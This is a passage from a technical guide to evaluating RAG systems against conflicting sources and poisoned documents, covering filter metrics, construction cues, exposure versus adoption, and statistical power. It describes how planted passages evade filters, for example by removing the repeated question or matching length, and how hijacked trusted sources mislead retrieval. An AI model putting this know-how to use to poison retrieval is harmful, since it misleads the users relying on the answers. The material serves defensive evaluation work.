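A weaker source could win by repeating itself. Schuster and colleagues tested this by setting a government table against a conflicting one from social media, which the models had trusted least. They increased the support for the social media claim in three ways:

| What the model sees | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
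| One copy of the table, with both users' names on it | 6.2 points |
| Two copies of the table, both from the same user | 30.0 points |

Every model switched to the social media claim when it appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. When a single copy carried two names, the models still favoured the government's claim. Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the text rather than from adding a second person. For the shoe customer, posting his fake notice twice could work almost as well as recruiting a friend to post it too.

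The researchers then told the models to consider how credible each source was and to ignore simple repetition. This helped but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

Evaluators should therefore keep the number of copies equal when they compare source labels. To test coordinated copies, they can use all three arrangements in the table to separate the effect of repeated text from that of additional support. The copies in this experiment were identical, so removing duplicates would have solved the problem. Real attackers can reword each copy, so a further test should include paraphrases.

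### What the experiment leaves out

Asking a model which sources are more credible is much quicker than observing which ones it follows, but it is a poor substitute. Schuster and colleagues showed models two source names without any conflicting facts and asked which was more credible. They ran 15 comparisons on each of 13 models, for 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model stated the same preference it had shown with the conflicting tables, but more strongly. In 38 cases, about one in five, the preference flipped. For instance, two models followed younger people over older ones when given conflicting tables but named the older people as more credible when asked.

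The main experiment used multiple-choice questions, and models may behave differently when they write a full answer or reason before replying. The researchers partly addressed this by adding a third option, "Can't be answered". Most models still chose one of the two claims most of the time, and 11 of the 13 models ranked the sources in the same order as before.

A more serious limit of the crossed design is that neither claim was true. Sarah Kim has no real date of birth, so the experiment shows which source a model follows but not whether it should. None of the sources was compromised either, so the experiment does not show how the models would handle a hijacked government page. The researchers point out that institutions do not always deserve more trust than individuals, citing a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper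 *Pravda* on atomic submarines.

### Simulating sources with a track record

A short label can give a source a reputation, but some systems estimate reliability from a source's past answers, so testing them requires sources that publish many documents. Hwang and colleagues simulated such sources with two settings. Coverage is the probability that a source addresses a question, and reliability is the probability that its answer is true. With coverage of 0.6 and reliability of 0.9, a source would address about 60 of 100 questions and answer about 54 correctly. In the researchers' worst-case test, the bad sources had a reliability of 0.1, so with the same coverage, each would answer only about 6 correctly.

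To fill these sources, the researchers collected correct passages from Wikipedia and had a language model write nine rewordings for each question. They also generated nine wrong answers per question and three passages for each of those answers. A source meant to be right received three of the correct passages, while one meant to be wrong received the three passages for a randomly chosen wrong answer.

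This collection was built to test RA-RAG, a system that estimates each source's reliability by comparing its answers with those of other sources, then gives more weight to the more reliable sources. In one test with nine sources and Llama 3 8B, ordinary RAG answered 74.0% of questions correctly when one source was unreliable and 47.2% when seven were. RA-RAG's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 55.7%. The questions came from public datasets and the models are old, so the difference between the two systems matters more than their exact scores.

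This simulation draws each bad source's errors at random from nine wrong answers, so two bad sources that are both wrong about a question agree only one time in nine. Real attackers would coordinate and plant the same target answer everywhere. Seven sources that agreed would probably look like a reliable majority, and a system that judges sources by agreement could trust them most. An evaluator can simulate both situations by drawing errors independently for unreliable sources and giving compromised sources the same wrong answer.

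Simulated sources also let an evaluator test what happens when someone takes over a reliable source. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that RA-RAG could be misled if someone hacked a reliable account, because it updates its reliability estimates only periodically. An evaluator could build up a source's record at a reliability of 0.9, lower its reliability to 0.1 without changing its name, and count how many questions the system answers before it stops relying on that source.

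### Using real pages that disagree

In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected real disagreements instead. They turned 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged into yes-or-no questions and saved the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of the claims. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had left the French national team because of President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. An Iranian news agency reported it as true, while the BBC reported that Pogba had called the story fake. Human reviewers confirmed a conflict for 287 of the claims.

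The researchers then gave models background information about each publisher, such as its record for accuracy. They tried using it to filter pages before ranking the search results, to adjust the ranking, or to inform the model as it wrote its answer. Informing the model as it wrote worked best. Adjusting the ranking sometimes reduced accuracy because the most credible sources did not always have the most relevant evidence.

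The reported gains are hard to interpret, however, because the correct answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 questions. A system that always said "no" would be right 79.5% of the time, and the best accuracy that Ge and colleagues reported on this set was 80.7%. They also reported a score that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" questions, which exposes the problem. Evaluators can avoid this imbalance in a new test by including equal numbers of each.

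Real pages also make it difficult to isolate the effect of the source. The BBC and the Iranian agency differed in name and reputation, but their articles also differed in wording and evidence. If a model's answer agreed with the BBC, the cause might have been the BBC's name or the content of Pogba's denial. Su and colleagues used 400 claims from this collection in their own experiment and swapped only the reliability ratings, leaving the articles unchanged. Other evaluators can combine real evidence with controlled labels in the same way.

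### Choosing between invented and real facts

People can check the answers to questions about real facts, but a model may already know them. Without any documents, Llama 3 8B answered 32.3% of one of Hwang and colleagues' question sets correctly. If a model ignores a false page about something it already knows, the evaluator learns little about how it judges sources. The evaluator should ask every question without documents first and report results separately for the questions the model can already answer.

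Invented facts largely remove this problem, although a model can still guess. For a real test of the shoe shop, thirty-four days would be a better choice than thirty, because so many shops use thirty.

The evaluator also has to decide which invented claim is true and give the system enough evidence to identify it. If one page gives thirty-four days and another gives sixty, and nothing else indicates which is right, the system has no good reason to choose either. The evidence could be a dated notice announcing the change or, for a takeover, a security alert or an independent page that repeats the original policy.

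Fictional sources have a similar weakness. A test with a made-up newspaper can show whether a model favours newspapers in general, but not whether it relies too heavily on the BBC. A sensible plan is to use invented facts and sources for the main comparisons, where control matters most, and then repeat a smaller set with real pages and names. If a label has a strong effect in the invented set but almost none in the real one, the evaluator should not assume that the effect found with invented material applies to the system in ordinary use.

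## Checking that poisoned documents are not recognisable by accident

Suppose an evaluator plants twenty false posts in the shoe shop's collection, and a filter that screens retrieved passages catches all twenty. If every planted post is about forty words long and every genuine page runs to several hundred, a filter that rejects short passages would do just as well. It would also let a long forgery through and reject a customer's short, correct reply. Matching the false claims across documents doesn't prevent this, because the filter can recognise the posts by their form, whatever they claim. Evaluators can look for accidental features of this kind, or *construction cues*, before running any filter.

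### From a suspicion score to a decision

Many filters score each retrieved passage for how suspicious it looks and reject those that reach a fixed *threshold*. The *miss rate* is the share of planted passages that the filter lets through. A lower threshold reduces the miss rate but usually raises the false-positive rate, because the filter also rejects more legitimate passages.

Another common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. A value well below 0.5 means the scores separate the two groups, but legitimate passages tend to have the higher scores.

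Suppose a filter scores nine passages:

| Passages | Suspicion scores |
|---|---|
| Four planted | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 |
| Five legitimate | 0.32, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |

The planted passage scores higher than the legitimate one in 19 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95, which looks excellent. But if the developer set the threshold at 0.5, the filter rejects nothing and its miss rate is 100%. A threshold of 0.25 would catch all four planted passages and wrongly reject one of the five legitimate ones. Choosing 0.25 is easy when the planted passages' scores are known, but an operator waiting for a real attack does not have those scores.

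### Two checks that need no filter

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) describes two measures that an evaluator can calculate from the planted and clean documents alone. *Containment* is the share of planted documents that include the target question word for word, ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. *Length overlap* is the share of planted documents whose word count falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean collection.

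PoisonedRAG's code adds the question to the start of each poisoned text, so containment is 100% in any test that runs the code. The public archive stores the texts without the question, so an evaluator who checked only the archive would measure 0%.

Kumar and Sahaym calculated both numbers for PoisonedRAG texts in four collections. They used the original texts for the general-knowledge questions and generated the others from the attack's published template.

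| Collection | Containment | Length overlap |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 100% | 100% |
| Medical | 100% | 0% |
| Financial | 100% | 91% |
| Legal | 100% | 0% |

The legal figure reflects the collection more than the attack, because every clean legal passage was exactly 150 words long. A high overlap can also be misleading. In the financial collection, a detector that treated short passages as suspicious had an AUROC of 0.098, because the planted texts tended to be longer than the clean ones, and reversing it would give 0.902. The general-knowledge texts all fell within the normal range but clustered at its short end, and word count alone had an AUROC of 0.806. Evaluators should therefore calculate the AUROC of word count as well as the overlap.

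On the medical texts, either short length or the presence of a question was enough to separate planted passages from clean ones perfectly. Four of the eight scoring systems that Kumar and Sahaym tested on these texts missed no planted passages, but that result cannot show that any of them detected more than these two cues.

The researchers then examined how 21 published evaluations of defences had built their planted texts:

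| Planted text | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contains the question word for word | 8 |
| Has a length or repetition cue instead | 5 |
| Uses another construction without the question | 2 |
| Cannot be determined from what was published | 6 |

In one of the five benchmarks with a length or repetition cue, the planted passages had 119 to 162 words and the clean ones had 100, so word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, one of the eight whose planted passages contain the question, detection-based defences had a negligible effect on most attacks, so an obvious cue helps only the filters that respond to it.

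Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the setting the defence would use, so readers cannot distinguish a precise filter from one that rejects almost everything. Even published rates can be hard to compare. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) counts any passage removed from a harmless set as a false positive and reports an average rate of 24%, although accuracy on harmless sets fell by only 4% to 6%. *RevPRAG* (2024) counts correct answers that its detector wrongly attributes to poisoning. Evaluators should state whether the rate refers to passages or answers.

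### Removing the question from planted passages

A construction cue matters only if filters depend on it. To test whether they do, Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the front of the original PoisonedRAG passages, left the rest unchanged, and compared how several filters handled the two versions.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGuard, a filter designed to work without examples of attacks. RAGuard splits each passage in two and measures each half's perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the wording a low probability. It rejects a passage if the perplexities of the two halves differ by an unusual amount, if either half has very high perplexity, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question.

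RAGuard sets its cut-offs for unusual passages using a random sample from the collection. With a typical setting, each cut-off excludes the most extreme 2.5% of the sample. The comparison between halves has a cut-off at each end and the other two tests have one each, so RAGuard could reject up to 10% of legitimate passages.

| RAGuard's results | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
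| AUROC | 0.953 | 0.758 |
| Miss rate | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| False-positive rate | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Planted passages retrieved before filtering | 99% | 93% |

The false claims were identical in both versions, so RAGuard's low miss rate depended heavily on the repeated question. The retriever still returned 93% of the edited passages, so the edit had not made them harmless. Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own version of RAGuard because they found no public code, and the original might perform differently.

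Two other filters, RAGDefender and the first stage of TrustRAG, could be run using their original code. Given five planted and five clean passages per question, TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the planted passages when they contained the question and 98.0% when it was deleted. RAGDefender removed 88.4% and 83.0%, respectively. Deleting the question made little difference because both filters look for groups of similar passages. But having five similar passages per question is also a cue created by the way the test was built, and some filters fail as the number of planted passages increases.

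A high removal rate can also mean that the filter has removed everything. When the researchers used only the retriever's top five results, all five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the model with no passages for 84. The removal rate was 99%, but most questions had no legitimate passages to distinguish from the planted ones.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

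Removing the question damaged both RAGuard's ranking and its decisions. Kumar and Sahaym's own filter, a small neural network, initially caught every planted passage with no false positives, but it failed in a different way when they removed the length cue from the medical passages. To do this, they lengthened the planted passages to match the clean ones by adding sentences from clean documents with the words shuffled, and left the false claims intact.

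The filter's AUROC was still 0.953, but its miss rate rose to 98.6%, so reporting only the AUROC would have made a nearly useless filter look good. As in the nine-passage example, most planted passages scored higher than most clean ones but fell below the threshold. With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean passages, the miss rate would have been 32.1%.

During training, the filter had learned to treat short passages as likely to be planted. When the researchers removed length from its inputs and retrained it, its miss rate on the longer passages fell from 98.8% to 2.6% in a smaller set of runs. A different kind of model, trained on all the original inputs, missed none of the longer passages. The failure therefore reflects how this network used length, and other trained filters would not necessarily fail the same way.

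With ordinary sentences as filler, RAGuard missed 51.9% of the planted passages, which seemed to show that it also depended on length. In a control that used shuffled sentences of the same length, it missed none. The filler's wording was changing the perplexity scores, so neither result isolated the effect of length. An earlier draft had led with a similar result for another perplexity filter, but the researchers withdrew that result after running this control.

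Testing only one cue can also mislead. Removing the question raised the miss rate of the researchers' filter by 0.9 percentage points on medical texts and 42.1 on financial ones. Matching the length with ordinary sentences raised it by 98.3 points on medical texts and 1.4 on financial ones. An evaluator who removed only the question from the medical texts might have wrongly concluded that the filter was judging their content.

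Once both cues were removed from the medical set, the filter ranked passages no better than chance. However, the retriever returned only 18% of those planted passages, so most of the attack failed before filtering. Evaluators should report how many edited passages the retriever still returns, because the filter's miss rate can look alarming even when few of those passages would reach the model.

Strong cues can also make it impossible to compare rules for setting the filter's threshold. On the original medical texts, nearly all the filter's scores were close to 0 or 1. Kumar and Sahaym tried three rules, including one based on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. The three rules made identical decisions in 12 of 26 combinations of collection, attack and text version, so those 12 tests cannot show which rule is best.

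### How much weight these findings can bear

Deleting the question gave the most convincing result, because that test changed only one thing in the attackers' original text. The lengthening result clearly shows how AUROC can mislead, but it mainly concerns a filter that nobody, including Kumar and Sahaym, proposes as a defence. In a test that simulated an attacker adapting to the filter's decisions, 97.7% of planted documents got past it.

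The researchers also acknowledge that two simple numbers cannot predict how each filter will behave. In 40 of the 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence, removing a cue had an effect in the wrong direction. They argue that the numbers can identify collections on which filters are likely to look perfect, but their evidence comes from only four collections. A collection that passes both checks may still contain other cues.

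Their experiments were small, with 40 test questions per collection, one main retriever and 21,000 to 34,000 documents, while other studies in this field often use millions of documents. With more competing documents, the retriever would probably return fewer of the passages without the question. The work is a preprint under review, and the researchers withdrew every number in an earlier version after finding serious errors. One error was that they had fitted a comparison system to the test collection using the correct labels.

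*TriShieldRAG* (2026) gives a simpler example of the same problem. One of its rules adds 0.5 to a document's suspicion score if the document contains the exact target question, and the filter blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more. Every planted text in a standard PoisonedRAG test contains that question, so the rule catches them all, whatever they claim. The study also tested passages without the question and reports that the standard results made the filter look considerably better than it was.

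### Source labels that give the answer away

TriShieldRAG has a second rule that ranks documents partly by their source. Curated sources have a trust weight of 1.0, unknown sources 0.5, and sources tagged "POISONED" 0.1. The evaluator added that tag when building the test, and a live system would not have it. Any benefit from the tag shows only that the ranking works when someone has already identified the planted documents.

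The leak is less obvious in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which tests a ranking method on 120 health documents. The method multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source:

| Type of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
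| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

All ten planted documents carried the user-generated or AI-generated label. A document's score is its similarity multiplied by a weight for its label, and the weight does not depend on whether the document's claims are true. A planted document with a similarity of 0.80 and a user-generated label would score 0.80 × 0.40, or 0.32, well below the 0.63 of a correct government page with a similarity of 0.70. With a government label, the same false document would score 0.72 and rank above the correct page.

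Even with this advantage, the method reduced the average share of planted documents in the top five results only from 32% to 28% across ten questions. The share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The study calls its partial success "structurally expected" because the planted documents all had low-trust labels. Ten questions are too few to establish whether so small a change was real.

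In the eight-cell grid, this test has no faulty documents with an official label, whether the fault comes from an honest mistake or a hijacked page. Because source and content do not vary independently, the test cannot show whether the method helps against false claims in general or only ranks certain types of source lower.

The evaluator can fix this by giving sound and faulty documents the same mix of labels. With 20 sound and 20 faulty documents about the shoe shop, ten of each would carry the "Official help centre" label and the rest a forum label. The label alone would then have an AUROC of 0.5. However, official pages are usually more accurate than forum posts, and a system that uses this fact would gain nothing from it on a balanced set. A second set with a realistic mix of labels can measure that benefit, but the evaluator should report its results separately.

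A source's identity can reveal that a document is planted even when its label does not. In Kumar and Sahaym's main experiments, the source identifiers separated planted from clean documents perfectly (AUROC 1.000), so the researchers did not count any result that used source trust as evidence of detection. At the shoe shop, a similar leak would occur if every planted post came from an account created on the day of the test.

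### A checklist to run before testing any system

1. Inspect the passages exactly as the system will receive them. The stored files may lack text that the test code adds later.
2. Count how many planted and how many legitimate documents contain the question word for word. If the shares differ, rewrite documents in either group until they match.
3. Compare the lengths of the two groups and calculate the AUROC of word count alone. Investigate any value far from 0.5, in either direction.
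4. Count near-identical passages per question in both groups. If only the planted group has them, add legitimate copies or a version with a single planted passage.
5. Try to separate the groups using only the source label, then only the date, account or file name. If one of these works, reassign it or hide it from the system.
6. Confirm that each false answer is false. *Architecture Matters* (2026) excluded 229 questions because the intended false answer could also be correct. A language model with web search made those decisions without human review, so a person should check at least a sample.
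7. Look for overlap between the test and any material used to train or adjust the system. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of biomedical claims, removes rows with overlapping evidence and checks whether its conclusions still hold.
8. Set the filter's threshold on one group of clean questions and measure false positives on another. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) uses 500 questions for the threshold and 200 for the measurement. The separation matters because one filter in Kumar and Sahaym's tests had a target of 1% and wrongly rejected 10.3%. Even 200 questions give only a rough figure: if the true rate is 5%, the measured rate will usually fall between 2% and 8%.
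9. Prepare a version of the planted documents without each suspected cue, and one without any of them. Check that the false claim is intact and the retriever still returns the documents.
10. Decide before the test which results to publish. For a filter, these should include the miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold it will use, the AUROC if it produces scores, and, when comparing filters, their miss rates at the same false-positive rate.

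## Measuring exposure, adoption and the final answer

Once the test documents have passed these checks, the evaluator can run the questions. For each question, the evaluator needs to record whether a faulty passage reached the model, how high it ranked and what kind of answer the model gave. An attack success rate (ASR) alone doesn't separate how often the search retrieves a false page from how often the model then relies on it.

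### Recording what the search returns

*Exposure* is the share of questions for which a faulty or compromised passage reaches the model's prompt. Studies of planted documents often call it Poison@k, because the passage has to rank among the top k. The measure also applies to unintentional errors. For example, if the shoe shop's old help article reaches the prompt for 60 of 100 questions about returns, exposure is 60%.

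The rank of the highest-ranked faulty passage and its *score margin* also show how close the faulty and sound passages were in retrieval. The score margin is the faulty passage's retrieval score minus the score of the highest-scoring sound passage. If the forged notice scores 0.82 and the current returns page scores 0.78, the margin is +0.04. A margin just below zero is a warning, because a small edit to the faulty passage could move it above the sound one. Keyword scores and embedding similarities use different scales, so evaluators should not compare margins across retrievers without rescaling them.

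The average rank of retrieved passages depends on k, because a passage in fourth place counts as retrieved only when k is at least four. Raising k can therefore worsen the average even if no passage moves. A top rank also does not guarantee adoption. *ToxicRAG* (2026) tested the same planted documents with four retrievers, and the attack success rate did not rise steadily with the share of questions on which a planted document ranked first. It ran each setting only once, so some of that irregularity may be noise.

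Exposure is harder to define when a system searches several times. *Architecture Matters* compares four designs, all running on GPT-5-mini. One is an agent that chooses its own searches, and the study measures the agent's exposure from its first search alone. A question therefore counts as unexposed if the false passage first appears in a later search, even if that passage produced the answer. A safer method is to count a question as exposed if the passage enters any prompt, and to log which search found it.

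### Sorting the answers

Each answer then goes into one of four groups:

| Outcome | Reply to "How long do I have to return a pair of shoes?" |
|---|---|
| Correct | "Thirty days." |
| Target answer | "Sixty days." |
| Other wrong answer | "Fourteen days." |
| Abstention | "I can't find the return period." |

The answer "fourteen days" misleads the customer but doesn't help the attacker, so it should not count towards the ASR. Evaluators should count abstentions separately because a system can lower its ASR by refusing to answer.

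Some replies are hedges that fit none of the four, such as "One page gives thirty days and another gives sixty." Counting hedges as successful attacks can reverse a comparison between systems. *Architecture Matters* tests a design in which separate copies of the model each read one retrieved passage and then debate the answer. Against one attack, this design had an ASR of 51.9%, or 478 of 921 questions, yet a judge model labelled only 14 of its answers as wrong. Most of the other successes must have been hedges, which made up 52.2% of its answers. The searching agent had a lower ASR of 45.9% but gave 270 wrong answers. The debate system looks slightly worse than the agent if hedges count as successes, and far better if they do not.

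The debate system also hedged on 29.6% of questions when there was no attack, so a large part of its hedging was not a response to poisoning. An evaluator could reasonably group hedges with abstentions, since the system does not settle on one answer, but should report the number of hedges separately because the customer still sees the false answer.

### Splitting the attack success rate in two

*Adoption* is the share of exposed questions on which the model asserts the passage's false claim. Suppose the evaluator asks 100 questions and the forged notice reaches the prompt for 60. The model gives the target answer to 30 of those 60 and to 2 of the other 40, perhaps by guessing. The ASR is (30 + 2) ÷ 100, or 32%.

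The same sum works for any test. Let e be exposure, a be adoption and b be the rate of target answers on questions without exposure. Exposed questions contribute e × a to the total. Unexposed questions make up 1 − e of the test and contribute (1 − e) × b. Therefore:

ASR = e·a + (1 − e)·b

In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32.

Suppose b is zero for two systems. The first has an exposure of 0.9 and an adoption of 0.3, and the second has the reverse, so both have an ASR of 27%. In the first, the search nearly always returns the false passage but the model usually doesn't adopt it, so the operator should start with the search, by removing bad pages, filtering the results or improving the ranking. In the second, the search returns the passage much less often but the model nearly always adopts it, so the operator should work on how the model handles conflicting evidence. Halving either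 factor would halve the ASR in both systems, but the larger factor usually has more room to fall.

Published results show how different the two factors can be. *Architecture Matters* tests each design with two kinds of planted passage that give the same false answer. One is a plain statement of 80 to 120 words. The other opens with the question and claims that outdated sources get the answer wrong. The table gives results for ordinary RAG, which reads ten passages, and a recursive system, which writes code to search whole articles, typically about 2,600 passages.

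| System and planted passage | Exposure | Adoption | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, plain passage | 61.5% | 52.1% | 32.8% |
| Recursive system, plain passage | 94.5% | 18.9% | 18.7% |
| Ordinary RAG, attack passage | about 100% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Recursive system, attack passage | about 100% | 27.0% | 27.0% |

With the plain passage, the recursive system had far more exposure than ordinary RAG but a lower ASR. The recursive system may reason better about conflicting evidence, or a single false passage may carry less weight among 2,600 than among ten. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. For ordinary RAG, e × a comes to 32.0%, so b must have been about 2%.

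The plain passage can roughly stand in for an honest mistake, although the researcher wrote it to contradict a known answer. With ordinary RAG, the attack passage produced an ASR 50.2 percentage points higher than the plain passage did. On questions where the search found both passages in their separate runs, the attack wording raised the ASR by 32.2 points. The researcher attributes the remaining 18.0 points to the attack passage reaching the model more often. A filter that only removed questions from planted passages would therefore leave much of this attack's advantage in place.

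b is not always small. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, 17 of Llama 3 8B's 100 answers contained the target answer before anyone had planted a passage, counting any mention of it. If b were 0.17 for both of the 27% systems above, the ASR would be 28.7% for the first and 38.9% for the second, because the second has many more unexposed questions. Evaluators should estimate b by running the same questions with clean retrieval.

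Exposure and adoption can also affect each other. A filter that removes clumsy forgeries leaves the persuasive ones, so adoption may rise as exposure falls. The evaluator therefore has to measure both again after any repair. The relationship between the two varies by type of system. *RAG Safety* (2025) measured them separately for systems that retrieve facts from knowledge graphs, and found that the attack polluted retrieval heavily but affected the answers less.

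### An experiment with 432 configurations

These measures are most useful when an evaluator changes the system's settings and watches which stage responds. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* did this with a *full factorial* design, which tests every combination of the chosen settings:

| Setting | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | HotpotQA, MS MARCO | 2 |
| Retriever | Keyword search (BM25), embeddings (BGE), graph of linked documents | 3 |
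| Passages retrieved (k) | 2, 3, 5 | 3 |
| Databases | One, poisoned; two, one poisoned; two, both poisoned | 3 |
| Passage length | 512 or 768 tokens | 2 |
| Overlap between passages | 64 or 100 tokens | 2 |
| Answering model | Llama 4 Scout, gpt-oss-120b | 2 |

HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, while MS MARCO questions draw on passages from the web. To make the two sets comparable, the researchers paired 100 questions from each set by similar meaning. They then planted text promoting a false answer to each question and measured exposure, rank, score margin and the final answers.

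They analysed the results with ordinary least squares regression, which finds the average effects that best fit all the configurations together. Each effect compares one option with a baseline, such as BM25 for retrievers. The table shows the largest effects, in percentage points. A dash means the effect was not among the five largest the study lists for that measure.

| Change | Exposure | Abstention | Correct | ASR |
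|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | – | −8.0 | −8.8 | +16.9 |
| Graph retriever instead of BM25 | −17.0 | +7.8 | +6.5 | −14.3 |
| Embeddings instead of BM25 | −4.0 | −2.5 | +9.8 | −7.3 |
| MS MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −10.3 | – | – | – |
| Five passages instead of two | +9.2 | −5.4 | – | – |
| Adding a clean second database | – | – | +6.0 | −4.4 |
| Poisoning the second database too | – | – | −6.6 | +6.2 |

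The choice of answering model had the largest effect on the attack success rate (ASR). Gpt-oss-120b abstained less often than Llama 4 Scout and was also correct less often, and these two differences add up to almost exactly the increase in ASR. An operator who saw only the lower abstention rate might have thought gpt-oss-120b was the more helpful model. Passage length and overlap made little difference.

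In each of the first three rows, the changes in abstention, correct answers and ASR add up to zero, apart from rounding. This would happen if the researchers had sorted every answer into those three groups, the only outcomes they describe. Wrong answers other than the target would then have no group of their own, so the ASR may include some ordinary mistakes.

### When an average describes neither case

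The numbers in that table are *main effects*, meaning the average effect of one setting across all the others. An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one setting depends on another. Suppose a graph retriever produces these attack success rates on two collections:

| | Keyword search | Graph retriever | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection A | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Collection B | 50% | 15% | −35 points |

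The main effect is an average drop of 20 points, which doesn't match the change in either collection. The interaction is the 30-point difference between the changes in the two collections. An operator who chose a retriever based on the average would be disappointed if their documents resembled collection A.

The 432-configuration study found a similar pattern. Its second regression allowed the effect of each setting to depend on one or two others. The researchers measured the strength of each interaction by averaging the absolute values of its coefficients. The interaction between question set and retriever was the strongest, at 0.155, followed by the one among question set, retriever and number of passages, at 0.134. The graph retriever reduced exposure most on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, exposure stayed high with every retriever and came close to 100% at larger values of k.

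Because these strengths ignore the signs, they do not show which combinations are safer, and random variation alone would produce values above zero. The study also reports its coefficients without confidence intervals, so the order of the weaker interactions is uncertain.

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, competition from correct passages made attacks less successful. This competition may explain part of the difference between question sets. Evaluators can check for it by counting the correct passages in the top k before planting anything.

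### Planted texts that suit keyword search

Keyword search may look weak partly because of how the researchers wrote their planted texts. BM25, a keyword search method, scores a passage by how often it contains the words in the question, with extra weight for rare words. The planted texts open with the question and repeat its key terms, which is close to ideal for a high BM25 score. The researchers limit their conclusion about retrievers to the attack they tested.

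A follow-up by the same team supports that caution. Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, spread each false claim across five documents that looked mostly harmless. They kept the main question words but did not have to open with the question. The team dropped the two passage-splitting settings, leaving 108 configurations, and the advantage of the other retrievers over BM25 shrank:

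| Effect compared with BM25 | Question-led text | Spread-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Graph retriever, exposure | −17.0 points | −6.8 points |
| Graph retriever, ASR | −14.3 points | −6.4 points |
| Embeddings, score margin | −0.402 | −0.050 |

Poisoning the second database became the largest influence on the attack success rate, raising it by 11.0 points. The finding about retrievers therefore depends heavily on the attack used. The follow-up can't show that the opening question caused the change, because Pereira and colleagues also changed the number of documents and how openly each one stated the claim. A direct test would run the same passages through all three retrievers, with and without the question.

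Both experiments vary pipeline settings and the spread of poison across databases. They do not vary content quality and source trust separately, because every test document they add is both false and planted, so they cannot show whether a graph retriever would also help with an outdated help article. The clean second database was a copy of the first, so its benefit may come from repeating correct passages. An independent source might have a different effect.

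### How many questions are enough

A test with 100 questions gives only a rough estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the usual calculation. For a rate p measured on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. If the rate is 50% on 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points, so the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

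This formula is unreliable for small tests and for rates near 0% or 100%. If an attack fails on all 100 questions, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the attack could never work. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time in simulations with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is 0% to 3.7% when an attack fails on all 100 questions.

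The estimate of adoption is even less certain than that of the ASR, because it uses only the exposed questions. With 100 questions and an exposure of 30%, the evaluator has 30 answers to estimate it from. If 27 of them adopt the false claim, the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%.

Comparisons between two systems are more precise when both answer the same questions. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 questions against one system and 40 against another. Treating the two results as unrelated gives a difference of 10 points, plus or minus 14, which could easily be chance. A *paired test* looks at which questions changed. In McNemar's test, a common choice for yes-or-no results, only these changes count:

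| | Attack fails only against the second system | Attack fails only against the first | Chance of a split this uneven if the systems were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent improvement | 12 | 2 | about 1% |
| Mixed changes | 30 | 20 | about 20% |

Both rows have the same pair of rates, 50% and 40%, but only the first gives good evidence of a real difference.

A paired test can still be too small to produce a significant result. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) made paired comparisons between versions of an attack on 100 targets per dataset, and none reached the usual 5% significance level. Evaluators can use a power calculation, which software such as *evalci* (2026) automates, to estimate in advance how many questions they need. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% requires nearly 390 questions per system if the results are unrelated. With pairing and changes as consistent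 as those in the first row, it requires about 110.

Models can also answer the same question differently each time. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* ran an attack three times on each of 150 targets. The attack failed every time on 93 targets, succeeded every time on 19, and had mixed results on the other 38, about a quarter. The study counts a target as successfully attacked if at least two of the three runs succeed. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question, which keeps more information. With either method, the sample size remains 150, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

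### Questions that share documents

Questions that depend on the same document are not independent either. If 20 of the shop's test questions retrieve the old help article, one unusually convincing sentence in it could affect all 20 answers. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, the 100 questions in each set fall into groups of ten that share planted passages. If the answers within each group always matched, the test would contain only ten independent results, and the interval around 50% would widen from about ±10 points to ±31. If answers in the same group had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would be about ±16 points.

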